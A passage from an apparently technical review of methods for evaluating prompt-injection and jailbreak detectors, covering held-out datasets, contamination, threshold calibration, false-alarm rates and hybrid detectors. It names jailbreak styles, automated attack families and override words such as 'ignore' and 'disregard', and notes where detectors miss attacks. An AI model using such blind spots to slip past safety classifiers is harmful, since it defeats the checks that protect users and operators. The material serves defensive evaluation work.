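| Enron | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Deepset | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| SafeGuard | 97.9% | 96.7% |

Datasets with a single label don't explain the whole gap. Fomin repeated the comparison with five datasets that contain a reasonable mixture of attacks and benign prompts, and the weighted gap was still 12.5 points.

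Fomin chose which layer of each model to use partly from the LODO results, which probably made some LODO scores slightly too high. For Llama, however, Fomin used the final layer even though another was marginally more accurate. The pooled AUROC combines scores from 17 separately trained classifiers, so it can fall when one classifier gives generally higher scores than another, even if both rank the prompts in their own test sets well.

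Fomin found that 10.5% of prompts, all of them benign, had exact duplicates in another dataset. LODO does not eliminate this leakage, contrary to Fomin's claim, because when one dataset is held out, the duplicates of its prompts stay in the training data. The false-positive rates under LODO may therefore be a little too low, so duplicates have to be removed before the first round.

### Removing the shortcuts

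If dataset style causes the gap, deleting the features that recognise that style might close the gap. Fomin tried this with the autoencoder version of the probe. Fomin compared the weights of its 50 most influential features in the full classifier with their weights after leaving out each dataset in turn. Fourteen features lost at least half their weight or changed sign in at least one round, and Fomin called these shortcuts.

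Removing all 14 features barely changed the average AUROC on the mixed datasets, which went from 0.867 to 0.866. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that these shortcuts cause the gap. Other features may carry the same information, so the classifier could still use the shortcut after the 14 are removed.

A second experiment suggests that some of the information that identifies a dataset also helps to identify attacks, which makes the two hard to separate. When Fomin removed the 16 directions in the model's internal signals that best identified datasets, LODO accuracy fell by 1.75 points, whereas removing 16 random directions changed it by only 0.02. Fomin tried seven interventions, including giving small datasets more weight, and the best improved LODO accuracy by 0.7 points.

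Removing some suspicious features doesn't guarantee that the data is clean, so evaluators comparing detectors still need to test them on new sources.

LODO takes 17 training runs for 17 datasets. Each run takes minutes for a linear probe, but could take a lot of compute for a large transformer. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* used a method that takes less compute, training on three sources and testing on others. It kept the test sources out of training, feature design, model selection and threshold tuning. The results depend more on which sources the evaluator holds out than they do with LODO, but the method is much better than a random split.

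### Holding out a type of attack

A new dataset can contain the same kinds of attack as the training data, so LODO doesn't fully test whether a detector can recognise a new kind. Evaluators can instead remove one type of attack from all the training data, or write new prompts. The table shows the score changes in each test, but their sizes aren't directly comparable because the studies use different measures and detectors.

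| What is new in the test | Study | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Fomin, Llama probe | AUROC 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Entire category of prompts | Fomin, Llama probe | AUROC 0.912 under LODO | About 0.884 |
| Type of jailbreak | *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, BERT | TPR 98.3% | 92% to 100% |
| Types of injection | Akhi, DeBERTa | Accuracy 100% | 75.5% |
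| Newly written prompts | *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Qwen3Guard | Accuracy 91.0% | 33.8% |

The jailbreak study reports only a small drop when it held out one type of jailbreak at a time. BERT caught 98.3% of jailbreaks on average across 30 random splits. On the held-out types, it caught 96% of character role-play prompts, 96% of prompts that simulate a jailbroken model, and every prompt that told the model to act as a superior version of itself or to enter "sudo mode". Its lowest rate was 92%, on ethical appeals, which argue that breaking the rules is morally right.

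These results are encouraging, but the test was easier than it sounds. Three of the five types belong to the same broader group, so when the study held out one of them, two similar types stayed in the training data. The training and test prompts also came from the same collections, so the classifier could still benefit from recognizing their style.

The type labels may have caused leakage too. People labelled only some of the jailbreaks, and a set of classifiers with accuracy above 80% labelled the rest. Any ethical appeal the classifiers mislabelled would have remained in the training data. The study also created reworded versions of prompts by translating them into Spanish and back and by substituting synonyms. It doesn't describe keeping a prompt and its reworded version on the same side of a split, so the 98.3% may also be too high.

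Fomin's version of this test held out every dataset in a category together, so both the attack type and the sources were new. Accuracy on plain harmful requests fell from 71.1% under LODO to 44.6%. The two datasets in that category resemble each other, so under LODO, training on one had helped the probe recognise the other. For jailbreaks, accuracy fell only from 70.8% to 69.8%, perhaps because that category's two datasets had little in common.

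Evaluators should hold out both the attack type and its sources when they have enough data. If they can do only one, LODO is better for claims about new traffic, and holding out attack types is better for claims about new attacks.

### Writing new prompts

Testing on new prompts is the only one of these tests that works on a released model without retraining it. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* tested ten guardrail models on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 that its author, Young, wrote for the study. Every model was less accurate on the new prompts, but the accuracy figures partly reflect a different mix of prompts. About 500 of the public prompts are benign, but only 10 of the new ones are. A model that flags almost nothing will therefore have much lower accuracy on the new prompts even if it catches the same share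 of attacks.

We can estimate the detection rates from the published figures if we assume that each model passes the same share of benign prompts in both groups. Llama Guard 3 8B passed 97.3% of benign prompts overall, so it would have passed about 487 of the 500 public ones. It classified 51.1% of all 1,300 public prompts correctly, or about 664. That leaves about 178 correct decisions on the 800 harmful prompts, a detection rate of about 22%.

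| Model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful prompts caught, public (derived) | Harmful prompts caught, new (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91% | 30% |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84% | 38% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 83% | 44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 50% | 49% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 22% | 19% |

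Llama Guard's 26-point accuracy gap almost disappears. Qwen3Guard's grows slightly, from 57 points to about 61, so the mix of prompts can't explain it. The new-prompt figures are uncertain by roughly eight points because there are so few prompts, which is far too little to account for a drop of this size.

A detector with a small gap can also still perform poorly. The study says Granite Guardian 3.2 generalises best, and it caught about half of the harmful prompts in each group. But it passed only 65.7% of benign prompts and wrongly flagged the rest.

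Young suggests that Qwen3Guard may have trained on the public prompts or overfitted to their style, but acknowledges that the results can't prove contamination. The new prompts also differ from the public ones. Many present a request as ordinary business; for example, someone claims to work for a vendor and asks how to get into the vendor database. These prompts contain few openly harmful words, so even an uncontaminated model could do worse on them.

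A better test of contamination would pair each public prompt with a newly written one that has the same type of request, attack method, length and degree of disguise. If detection still fell sharply on the new prompts, contamination would be a more convincing explanation.

### Released models with undisclosed training data

Evaluators can't run LODO on a model that someone else has trained, and they often don't know which datasets to avoid. Testing on several sources at least shows whether a good result depends on one of them. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested three released detectors on a public jailbreak collection, direct injections from Deepset, and documents containing instructions that change what the model does, such as telling it to translate or encode its output.

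| Detector | AUROC, jailbreaks | AUROC, direct injections | AUROC, instructions in documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M version | 0.993 | 0.942 | 0.625 |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.986 | 0.882 | 0.424 |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22M version | 0.955 | 0.777 | 0.585 |

A comparison that used only the jailbreak collection would have made all three detectors look excellent. Biswas describes those prompts as close to what the detectors were built to catch. Biswas also found no near copies between the test sources, but this can't show whether any of those sources were in the detectors' training data.

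A suspiciously high score doesn't prove contamination. *GuardNet* reports that ProtectAI v2 had an F1 of 1.000 on a benchmark that overlaps with public data, and treats this as evidence of memorisation. It contrasts the result with the detector's weaker performance on JBB-Behaviors, a set of 200 prompts from JailbreakBench. The JBB-Behaviors prompts are plain requests, which ProtectAI's detector isn't designed to flag even when they are harmful, so it would probably have scored badly on them whether or not it had memorised the other benchmark.

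Detectors built on pretrained language models may also be contaminated through the pretraining data. Goehausen and Sousa argue that popular injection datasets are almost certainly in the pretraining data of modern models, including the one their own detector uses. Such contamination is probably less serious than fine-tuning on test prompts with their correct labels, but removing test prompts from the fine-tuning data won't fix it.

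The most direct way to keep test prompts out of the training data is to use prompts written after the newest detector in the comparison was released. For a detector that runs on a vendor's servers, the relevant date is its last update, which the vendor may not announce. Evaluators also need to check newly posted prompts against older collections, since people keep reposting old templates with new requests.

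The drawback is that the test set goes out of date. If a table from 2026 uses prompts from that year, evaluators can't fairly add a detector from 2027, because it may have been trained on those prompts. They would have to collect new prompts and rerun every older detector, and some hosted versions may no longer exist. Each edition of the benchmark would also contain different prompts, so a detector's score might change between editions only because one was harder.

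A private test set stays useful longer, but readers can't inspect its labels or rerun the comparison. Young, for example, withheld the detailed attack templates to prevent misuse, so outsiders can't check how many of the business requests they would call harmful. A test set also can't stay fully private if the comparison includes hosted detectors, because evaluators have to send the prompts to each vendor.

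Corll released hashes and instructions for rebuilding the Mirror data from public sources, because licences differed on whether others could redistribute the prompts. An evaluator with a private test set could also publish hashes. A developer could then check its training data for exact copies without receiving the prompts, and the evaluator could later show that nobody had changed the set. Hashes can't be used to find near copies, so a developer's own audit, like the one by Oblakov and colleagues, is still valuable.

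Evaluators can get some of the benefits of both approaches by collecting new prompts and dividing them at random into two halves. They publish one half with its labels and keep the other private until the next edition. Readers can then rerun the comparison on the public half. A detector should at first score about the same on both halves. If a later version does much better on the public half than on the private one, its developers probably trained it on the published prompts.

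## Setting thresholds and counting false alarms

Even with clean test data, evaluators can rank detectors wrongly if they run them at mismatched thresholds. A true-positive rate (TPR) means little without the false-positive rate (FPR) at the same threshold, but many papers leave out the FPR and report F1 instead.

### How F1 hides false alarms

Three defences have an F1 of about 0.56 in Zizzo and colleagues' table for IBM's unseen sources. The table omits FPR, but precision, recall and the numbers of attacks and benign prompts are enough to calculate it. Granite Guardian 3.0, one of the three, caught 355 of the 376 attacks with a precision of 0.398, so it raised 355 / 0.398 ≈ 892 alarms, of which 537 were false. Dividing 537 by the 10,327 benign prompts gives an FPR of 5.2%.

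| Defence | F1 | Attacks caught, of 376 | False alarms (derived) | FPR (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.565 | 149 | 2 | 0.02% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.561 | 207 | 155 | 1.5% |
| Granite Guardian 3.0 | 0.560 | 355 | 537 | 5.2% |

Granite Guardian caught more than twice as many attacks as the random forest but raised over 250 times as many false alarms. A company might prefer the random forest if it blocks every flagged prompt, or Granite Guardian if it sends flagged prompts to a second check. These figures don't show which detector better separates attacks from benign prompts, because the random forest would have caught more attacks at a lower threshold.

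Recent comparisons have the same problem. *GuardrailAgent* (2026), a paper on an agent-based jailbreak defence, reports an F1 of 0.958 for its own system and less than 0.835 for every baseline. The new system's FPR was 1.6%, compared with 0.6% for Prompt Guard and 0.1% for Llama Guard 4. With thresholds set to give a 1.6% FPR, those two baselines might have caught more attacks, which could account for some of the gap. That explanation doesn't apply to OpenAI's moderation service, which had a higher FPR (2.2%) than the new system and a lower F1.

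### Matching detectors at one false-positive rate

The fairest solution is to give every detector the same allowance of false alarms and compare how many attacks each one catches:

1. Collect benign prompts that resemble the application's traffic, and divide them into a calibration set and a test set.
2. Choose a target FPR, such as 1%.
3. Score the calibration prompts with each detector, and set its threshold so that 1% of them score above it.
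4. Freeze the thresholds.
5. Run the detectors on the benign test prompts and the attacks, then report both the FPR and the TPR.

For a 1% false positive rate (FPR) on 1,000 benign calibration prompts, the threshold is the eleventh-highest score, and the detector flags the ten prompts that score above it. Ties can make exactly 1% impossible. If 40 of the prompts share the top score, the detector can flag either all of them (4%) or none (0%), and the paper should report the FPR it used.

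This method uses no attacks to set the threshold, so the result doesn't depend on which attacks the evaluator collected. Choosing the threshold with the best F1 is less stable. For Fomin's activation probe, that threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across datasets.

The target FPR should depend on how many false alarms are acceptable in the application. A team that receives 10,000 benign prompts a day and can review 50 false alarms needs an FPR of at most 0.5%. If there is no particular application, reporting TPR at 1% and 5% FPR shows how much detection falls as the limit gets stricter.

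A low target FPR requires many calibration prompts. With 200 prompts, the threshold for a 1% FPR depends on the three highest scores, so chance has a large effect on it. The table shows where the true FPR would fall 95% of the time if the calibration prompts were a random sample of the traffic.

| Calibration prompts | Likely true FPR for a 1% target |
|---|---|
| 200 | 0.3% to 3.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% to 1.8% |
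| 10,000 | 0.8% to 1.2% |

The test set also needs to be large. A detector that raises no false alarms on 100 benign prompts could still have a true FPR of 3%, since a detector with that rate would raise none about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰).

*Passing the Test You Trained On* sets each detector's threshold to give 1% false alarms on the same benign prompts that it uses for the test. The detectors' false-alarm rates therefore match exactly, but the paper acknowledges that this favours the detectors, because anyone using one in a real application has to choose the threshold in advance.

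### Detectors that only answer yes or no

When a guardrail model or LLM judge answers yes or no, the evaluator can use the answer's token probabilities as a score if they are available. *Passing the Test You Trained On* takes the probability of "Yes" relative to "No" at the first token of the answer, adding up the probabilities of each word's variants. Biswas also uses token probabilities instead of asking the judge to state its confidence.

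When the probabilities aren't available, the evaluator can measure the yes/no detector's FPR and adjust the other detector's threshold to match it. Fomin did this with the activation probe. At its default threshold, the probe caught 71.2% of jailbreaks with an FPR of 6.8% and seemed to beat all three baselines below.

| Baseline | Its FPR | Jailbreaks caught by the baseline | Jailbreaks caught by the probe at that FPR |
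|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0.4% | 48.5% | 20.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3.0% | 28.9% | 55.6% |
| LLM judge | 4.4% | 60.0% | 62.7% |

At matched FPRs, the probe goes from 22.7 points ahead of Prompt Guard 2 to 28.1 points behind it. Its lead over the judge shrinks from 11.2 points to 2.7, and only its lead over Llama Guard is still large.

Yes/no detectors can't be matched this way. If one catches more attacks with fewer false alarms, it is better on that test set. Otherwise, the evaluator can divide the extra false alarms by the extra attacks caught. In IBM's table, Granite Guardian caught 13 more attacks than DeBERTa and raised about 237 more false alarms (537 against 300), or about 18 for each extra attack.

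### When attacks are rare

Benchmarks often contain about as many attacks as benign prompts, but most applications probably receive far fewer attacks. The table shows a detector with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1% on a million prompts.

| | Balanced benchmark | One attack per 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks caught | 450,000 of 500,000 | 900 of 1,000 |
| Benign prompts flagged | 5,000 of 500,000 | 9,990 of 999,000 |
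| Precision | 98.9% | 8.3% |
| F1 | 0.94 | 0.15 |

The detector is equally good in both columns. But when attacks are rare, more than nine in ten of its alarms are false, because 1% of the many benign prompts is a larger number than 90% of the few attacks. For half of the alarms to be real, the FPR would have to fall to about 0.09%.

This is why a precision or F1 score from a benchmark can't be carried over to an application. TPR and FPR don't depend on the share of attacks, so readers can use them to estimate precision for their own traffic. If *p* is the share of prompts that are attacks:

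precision = *p* × TPR / (*p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × FPR)

Shire and Kim trained a DeBERTa classifier with an F1 of 0.988 and an FPR of 1.24%, which imply a TPR of about 98.7%. If one in 1,000 prompts were an attack, only about 7% of the classifier's alarms would be real.

The two IBM defences have nearly equal F1 scores, but at this rate about 1.8% of Granite Guardian's alarms would be real, compared with about 67% of the random forest's. The 67% figure is very uncertain because it is based on just two false alarms. A 95% interval for the random forest's FPR gives a precision from about 36% to 94%.

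Operators often don't know how many attacks they receive, so papers should report precision at a few plausible attack rates, such as one in 100, one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 prompts.

### Thresholds that fail on real users' prompts

A threshold keeps its FPR only if the calibration prompts resemble the traffic. Tehabsim and colleagues tested this in November 2026 with four detectors that use a language model's internal signals:

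- MTK compares a prompt with stored benign and malicious examples at each layer of the model.
- GradSafe compares gradients, which describe how training on a prompt would change the model, with those of known safe and unsafe prompts.
- HiddenDetect analyses the model's hidden states.
- A linear activation probe learns from the same 1,600 examples that MTK stores.

They added a perplexity filter that checks the text section by section and ran all five detectors with Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B.

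The attacks came from twelve families. Two append machine-tuned text to a request (SAA and nanoGCG), one translates the request into Zulu, one evolves jailbreak templates (AutoDAN), and one splits the request into parts (DrAttack). Two use a language model to keep refining the prompt (PAIR and TAP). Three use persuasive rewordings from different models. The last two are jailbreaks collected from the internet and the JailJudge set.

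The team set every threshold to give an FPR of 5% on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. It then measured the FPR on 500 benign user prompts from ToxicChat.

| Detector | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
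| Perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

MTK flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of real users' benign prompts, or 2.3 to 5.4 times the 5% target. With 200 calibration prompts, chance alone could produce a false positive rate of up to about 9%, so the three results between 6.8% and 7.8% aren't good evidence of a problem. Most of the other results are well above 9%.

When the team calibrated MTK on equally small samples from ToxicChat, the FPR was lower than with Dolly, so the small calibration set doesn't explain the gap. Results on WildChat, another collection of real users' prompts, were similar to those on ToxicChat, and removing prompts with obvious jailbreak markers made little difference. Thresholds also transferred better between ToxicChat and WildChat than from Dolly to either.

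Part of the explanation for MTK and the linear probe is that their benign examples included other prompts from Dolly. New Dolly prompts therefore got low scores, which made the threshold too low for other traffic.

A threshold that is too low also makes detection look better. With Llama 2, MTK caught an average of 96.5% of attacks at the threshold set on Dolly, but 57.0% at one set on ToxicChat. A paper that calibrated on Dolly and reported the FPR only on Dolly would have made MTK look excellent.

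### High AUROC, low detection

AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, but it averages over the whole range of FPRs, including rates that no application would accept. With Llama 3, MTK had an AUROC of 0.918 on the SAA family but caught only 0.2% of those attacks (one in 500) at a threshold set for a 5% FPR.

These two results are compatible. Suppose all the SAA prompts had nearly the same score and about 8% of benign prompts scored higher. The AUROC would be about 0.92, but a threshold that flagged only 5% of benign prompts would be above all the SAA scores, so the detector would miss every SAA prompt.

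The results with Llama 2 fit this explanation. MTK caught 11.4% of the SAA prompts at a measured FPR of 5.4%, and all of them at 7.6%. Because a small calibration error could change the TPR this much, a paper should report the TPR at several FPRs for each attack family.

The stricter 1% limit changed the ranking too. These are the averages over the twelve families with Llama 3:

| Detector | AUROC | TPR at 5% FPR | TPR at 1% FPR | SAA prompts caught at 1% FPR |
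|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 0.962 | 74.2% | 17.4% | 0% |
| GradSafe | 0.947 | 64.6% | 20.0% | 0% |
| Linear probe | 0.938 | 68.3% | 41.6% | 0% |
| Perplexity | 0.595 | 23.3% | 16.0% | 100% |
| HiddenDetect | 0.591 | 8.5% | 1.2% | 0% |

MTK ranks first by AUROC and at a 5% false-alarm rate, but third at 1%, where it barely beats perplexity. The linear probe's average of 41.6% is the highest any internal detector reached at 1% with any of the four models. Perplexity has a poor AUROC because it misses most fluent attacks, yet it catches every SAA prompt.

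The averages should be read with some caution because they give a family with 19 prompts the same weight as one with 500, and three of the twelve families are versions of the same persuasion method. Tehabsim and colleagues adapted HiddenDetect and most of the GradSafe configurations themselves, so they warn against treating the results as a ranking of those detectors. The four language models date from 2023 and 2024, and results might differ on newer ones.

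Changing MTK's stored examples can affect its detection rate as much as changing the threshold. When the team replaced 200 of the malicious examples with prompts in the style of SAA, detection of SAA with Llama 3 rose from 0.2% to 100%, while the average for the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. With Mistral, the same change lowered SAA detection from 43.8% to 32.4% and the average for the others from 47.2% to 9.5%. The team recalibrated the threshold each time, so a looser threshold can't explain the gains. A fair comparison has to treat the stored examples as training data, because adding examples of a test family gives the detector information about the attacks used to test it.

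### Choosing the benign prompts

The best data for setting the threshold is ordinary traffic from the application's own logs, with the attacks removed. ToxicChat and WildChat are reasonable substitutes when the application is a general chatbot, but not when it is a tool that reads invoices or code.

Hard benign sets answer a different question: whether a detector confuses alarming words with attacks. Three are common:

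- XSTest includes harmless questions such as "How can I kill a Python process?" It also contains harmful prompts, which evaluators must leave out when they calculate the FPR.
- OR-Bench contains harmless prompts that safety-trained models may wrongly refuse. MTK's stored examples include 200 of them, so a test of MTK should use others.
- NotInject has 339 harmless prompts that contain words typical of prompt injections. Its creators note that it may underestimate false alarms on more realistic prompts.

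Evaluators should report these sets separately from ordinary traffic, because a combined FPR mostly reflects how many hard prompts they included. Shire and Kim's results show how far apart the rates can be:

| Classifier | Ordinary benign prompts | Hard prompts from public collections | Hard prompts written for the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 5.1% | 46.2% | 33.2% |
| DistilBERT | 2.5% | 46.1% | 48.4% |
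| DeBERTa | 1.2% | 31.4% | 48.1% |

With separate rates, an operator can estimate the FPR for a particular application. If 1% of benign traffic resembled the hard prompts from public collections, DeBERTa would flag about 1.5% of all benign prompts. If 20% did, as might happen at a security company, DeBERTa would flag about 7%.

The source of the hard benign prompts also affects the results. DeBERTa has fewer false alarms than the word-count model on prompts from public collections but more on prompts that Shire and Kim wrote. Adding hard benign prompts to the training data nearly eliminated false alarms on the written set but left many on the collected one. A developer who trains on hard prompts and tests on similar ones could wrongly conclude that false alarms are no longer a problem.

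Changing the threshold didn't solve the problem either. Among thresholds that kept F1 at 0.95 or higher, DeBERTa's lowest FPR on the collected prompts averaged 22.6%. In one training run, 32.1% of all the hard prompts scored at least 0.9, so many of the false alarms were far above the threshold.

Mislabelled attacks in a hard benign set would make a good detector look worse. Shire and Kim had two people label a sample of 200 prompts as benign or not, and the two labellers agreed on 199.

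Even easy benign prompts can trigger false alarms if they have an unusual form. SmoothLLM makes several scrambled copies of a prompt and checks whether the model refuses them. Zizzo and colleagues found that it raised many false alarms on XSTest and also on BoolQ, which consists of ordinary yes/no questions from Google searches. One possible reason is that scrambling makes a question unintelligible, so the model's reply includes "I'm sorry", which counts as a refusal. SmoothLLM's FPR on all the familiar benign prompts was about 15% (1,430 / 9,543). The evaluation in its original paper didn't reveal this weakness, which is a good reason to report the FPR for each benign dataset.

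The form of the input matters even more for detectors that screen the output of an agent's tools. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 30.1% of harmless tool outputs in AgentDojo, a benchmark for AI agents. Since each task involved several outputs, 69.1% of tasks had at least one false alarm. If a single alarm stops the task, the false alarm rate per task is more useful than the rate per output.

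### When the traffic changes

Biswas measured how well a fixed threshold maintains its false positive rate (FPR) when the prompts change. For three released detectors and an LLM judge (Qwen2.5-7B), Biswas set the threshold to give an FPR of 1% on Deepset's benign prompts, then applied it unchanged to the benign prompts in three other collections.

| Detector | Deepset | Jailbreak collection | Emails and tables | NotInject |
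|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 1.0% | 1.3% | 39.7% | 46.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M version | 1.0% | 16.6% | 14.5% | 19.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22M version | 1.0% | 19.6% | 2.7% | 13.0% |
| LLM judge | 1.0% | 8.8% | 0.1% | 2.9% |

The first column is 1.0% by design because it uses the calibration prompts. There were only 399 of these, so about four prompts determined each threshold. Chance could explain some of the variation, but not an increase from 1% to 40%.

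The threshold can also become too strict. On documents with hidden instructions that change what a model does, the LLM judge had an AUROC of 0.909 but missed 80.5% of the attacks. It flagged only 0.1% of the benign documents, so a lower threshold would have caught more attacks while keeping the FPR within 1%.

Recalibration doesn't help a detector that can't separate attacks from benign documents, such as ProtectAI v2 on the same attacks. When Biswas reset its threshold to give a 1% FPR on the benign documents, the detector missed 99.3% of the attacks.

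Hard benign prompts are a poor choice for setting the threshold, because avoiding false alarms on them can require a threshold that lets most jailbreaks through. When Biswas calibrated ProtectAI v2 on NotInject, a set of such prompts, the detector missed 94.7% of jailbreaks, compared with 13.6% when the threshold was set on Deepset.

"Calibration" can also refer to whether scores work as probabilities. If they do, about 80% of the prompts that score 0.8 are attacks. The usual measure, calibration error, groups prompts by score and averages the gap between the scores and the actual share of attacks in each group. This error can be low just because attacks are rare. The larger Prompt Guard 2 had an error of 0.062 on 838 documents that contained scams or misinformation, but only 60 of them contained attacks, so a detector that gave every document a score of 0 would have had an error of 0.072.

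On the attacks alone, the error was 0.907, so the attacks scored 0.093 on average. This figure can't by itself establish the severe miscalibration that Biswas infers from it, because a detector that gave every document a score of 0.072 would be perfectly calibrated overall and still have an error of 0.928 on the attacks. The figure does show that many attacks score very low. Across Biswas's tests of the released detectors, the missed attacks had average scores of about 0.001 to 0.007, so a person reviewing prompts that score near 0.5 wouldn't find them.

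A threshold can also fail when the traffic stays the same but the protected model changes. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) studies this problem in activation probes, which depend on the protected model's internal signals. It counts a probe as damaged if an update at least doubles its FPR or cuts it by at least half. AUROC can miss this damage because if an update raised every score by the same amount, AUROC would stay the same while the FPR increased. Operators should therefore measure the FPR again after each model update.

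### When a miss is very costly

Some applications can accept many false alarms because one missed attack could be disastrous. *ScopeJudge* (2026) argues this for monitors that check the actions of AI agents used in offensive security. A miss lets an agent act outside its permitted scope, while a false alarm only sends a legitimate action to a person for approval. The paper recommends one operating point that catches as much as possible before precision drops sharply, and another that keeps recall high at low cost.

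Whether a few more detections justify the extra false alarms depends on how rare attacks are. Suppose an application receives 100,000 benign prompts and 100 attacks a day. At the rates in IBM's unseen test, Granite Guardian would catch about 3.5 more attacks a day than DeBERTa and raise about 2,300 more false alarms. Granite Guardian would be the better choice only if missing one attack did more harm than about 660 false alarms. In IBM's own test set, where attacks were much more common, the break-even point was 18 false alarms per missed attack.

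When catching attacks is the priority, the evaluator can match the detectors by TPR instead. Each threshold is set to catch, say, 99% of the attacks in a validation set, and the evaluator then compares the FPRs on separate prompts. These thresholds depend on the validation attacks, so the paper also has to report the TPR on new attack types, where it may be much lower than 99%.

The paper still needs to report the FPR, the precision at a realistic attack rate, and the expected number of alarms per day. Without them, a detector that flags everything would rank first with a TPR of 100%. *ScopeJudge* also warns of approval fatigue. At an FPR of 5.2%, reviewers in the example would see about 5,200 false alarms a day. If they began approving flagged prompts without reading them, many of the attacks the detector caught would get through.

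## Testing whether a hybrid detector's gain is real

A hybrid detector has at least two components, so a good score doesn't show which of them produced it. The transformer and its training data may account for the entire score, with the new component adding nothing. Developers can check this with an ablation, in which they remove one component, retrain the rest on the same data, and compare the two versions.

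### What to compare a hybrid with

An ablation should compare the detector with and without the added component at the same false-positive rate. Suppose a classifier catches 80% of attacks, and its developers add a component that flags 5% of all prompts at random. If the system blocks every prompt that either one flags, recall rises to 81% (80 + 0.05 × 20). The random component can't distinguish attacks from benign prompts, but it would appear to add a one-point gain if the ablation reported only recall.

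Two more comparisons are useful:

| Compare the hybrid with | If the hybrid isn't better |
|---|---|
| The same system without one component | That component adds nothing |
| A single model of the same total size | Extra size would have helped as much as the new design |
| A simple average of the components' scores | The learned way of combining them is unnecessary |

When a hybrid detector adds only a handful of rules to a transformer, the transformer alone is a baseline of about the right size. For a hybrid of several neural networks, evaluators can build the baseline by training several copies of the best network with different random seeds and averaging their scores.

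Averaging scores is an easy way to build a hybrid detector. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), which detects jailbreaks of diffusion language models, takes a weighted average of a prompt score and a response score. It tries 99 weights and chooses both the weight and the threshold on validation data. *GuardNet* takes the mean of its components' outputs. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) point out in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* that any combination helps only when its components fail on different inputs.

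A component can contribute much less than the hybrid's full lead over other detectors. In *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling*, Hashmi, Patel and Yin (2026) combined word-based classifiers, hand-written rules and checks for conflicts between the user's request and the retrieved email. Their hybrid had a mean F1 of 0.406 on five benchmarks, against 0.216 for the best of five released detectors that they didn't retrain. Without the conflict checks it scored 0.348, so those checks account for 0.058 of the 0.190 lead. Hashmi and colleagues also used the ablation to choose the final configuration. If they chose it on the test benchmarks, 0.058 is probably a little high, since the best score among several variants tends to be partly due to chance.

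A paper that changes both the classifier and the training data should also include a version with only one of the changes. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) includes one. Its standard activation probe flagged a median of 80% of clean inputs matched to attacks, while a new classifier trained on new data flagged 17%. When trained on the old data, the new classifier still flagged most of the clean inputs, so the drop in false alarms came from the new data.

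Sometimes a single component beats the hybrid. In *CrackedPDFs* (2026), a benchmark of injections hidden in PDF files, the hybrid had an F1 of 0.960, while a word-count model that used only the text got a perfect score. *CrackedPDFs* discounts that score because an audit found shortcuts in the data. That seems right, but a hybrid cannot show a gain on a test that word counts alone can solve perfectly.

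### DeBERTa with hand-written rules

*Detection Method for Prompt Injection* (Ji, Li and Mao, 2025) presents a hybrid detector called DMPI-PMHFE, which processes each prompt through two channels. In the first, DeBERTa turns the prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. In the second, ten rules each output 1 if they match the prompt and 0 if they don't. A small neural network takes both sets of numbers and outputs the probability that the prompt is an attack.

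Eight of the rules look for particular words. Ji and colleagues took frequent words from attacks in the training data and added synonyms from WordNet, a database of English words. One rule covers "ignore", "disregard" and similar words, and another covers praise such as "great" and "excellent". The last two rules look for structural patterns, either a series of question-and-answer pairs, which some attacks use as fake examples for the model to imitate, or the same word repeated several times. Many harmless prompts contain "great", so a match isn't enough to classify a prompt as an attack. The network learns how much weight to give each rule.

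Ji and colleagues trained the detector on 10,400 prompts from a dataset they call safeguard-v2. They tested it on about 1,300 others from the same dataset and on two outside sets, ivanleomk-v2 (610 prompts) and deepset-v2 (354). On deepset-v2, F1 was 84.21 for DeBERTa alone, 86.52 with the word rules, and 90.21 with all ten rules.

F1 doesn't show how many false alarms a detector raised, but the published figures are enough to calculate the number. On deepset-v2, DeBERTa alone caught 120 of 154 attacks (77.92% recall), and 120 of its 131 alarms were correct (91.60% precision), so 11 were false. The table gives recall and the calculated number of false alarms for each test set. InjecGuard is the best of the four baselines.

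| Test set | DeBERTa alone | With all ten rules | InjecGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| safeguard-v2 | 93.3%, 2 false alarms | 98.6%, about 10 | 95.2%, 4 |
| ivanleomk-v2 | 91.7%, 9 | 93.9%, 7 | 92.2%, 3 |
| deepset-v2 | 77.9%, 11 | 84.3%, 4 | 79.9%, 3 |

On the paper's main test set, safeguard-v2, adding the rules raised the number of false positives from 2 to about 10, and the hybrid's precision of 98.00% was the lowest of the five detectors. The paper nevertheless concludes that the hybrid effectively reduces false positives. Lowering the threshold on DeBERTa alone could have produced some of the hybrid's extra recall on safeguard-v2.

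The two outside sets are better evidence that the rules help, because recall rose and false alarms fell, which changing the threshold alone cannot do.

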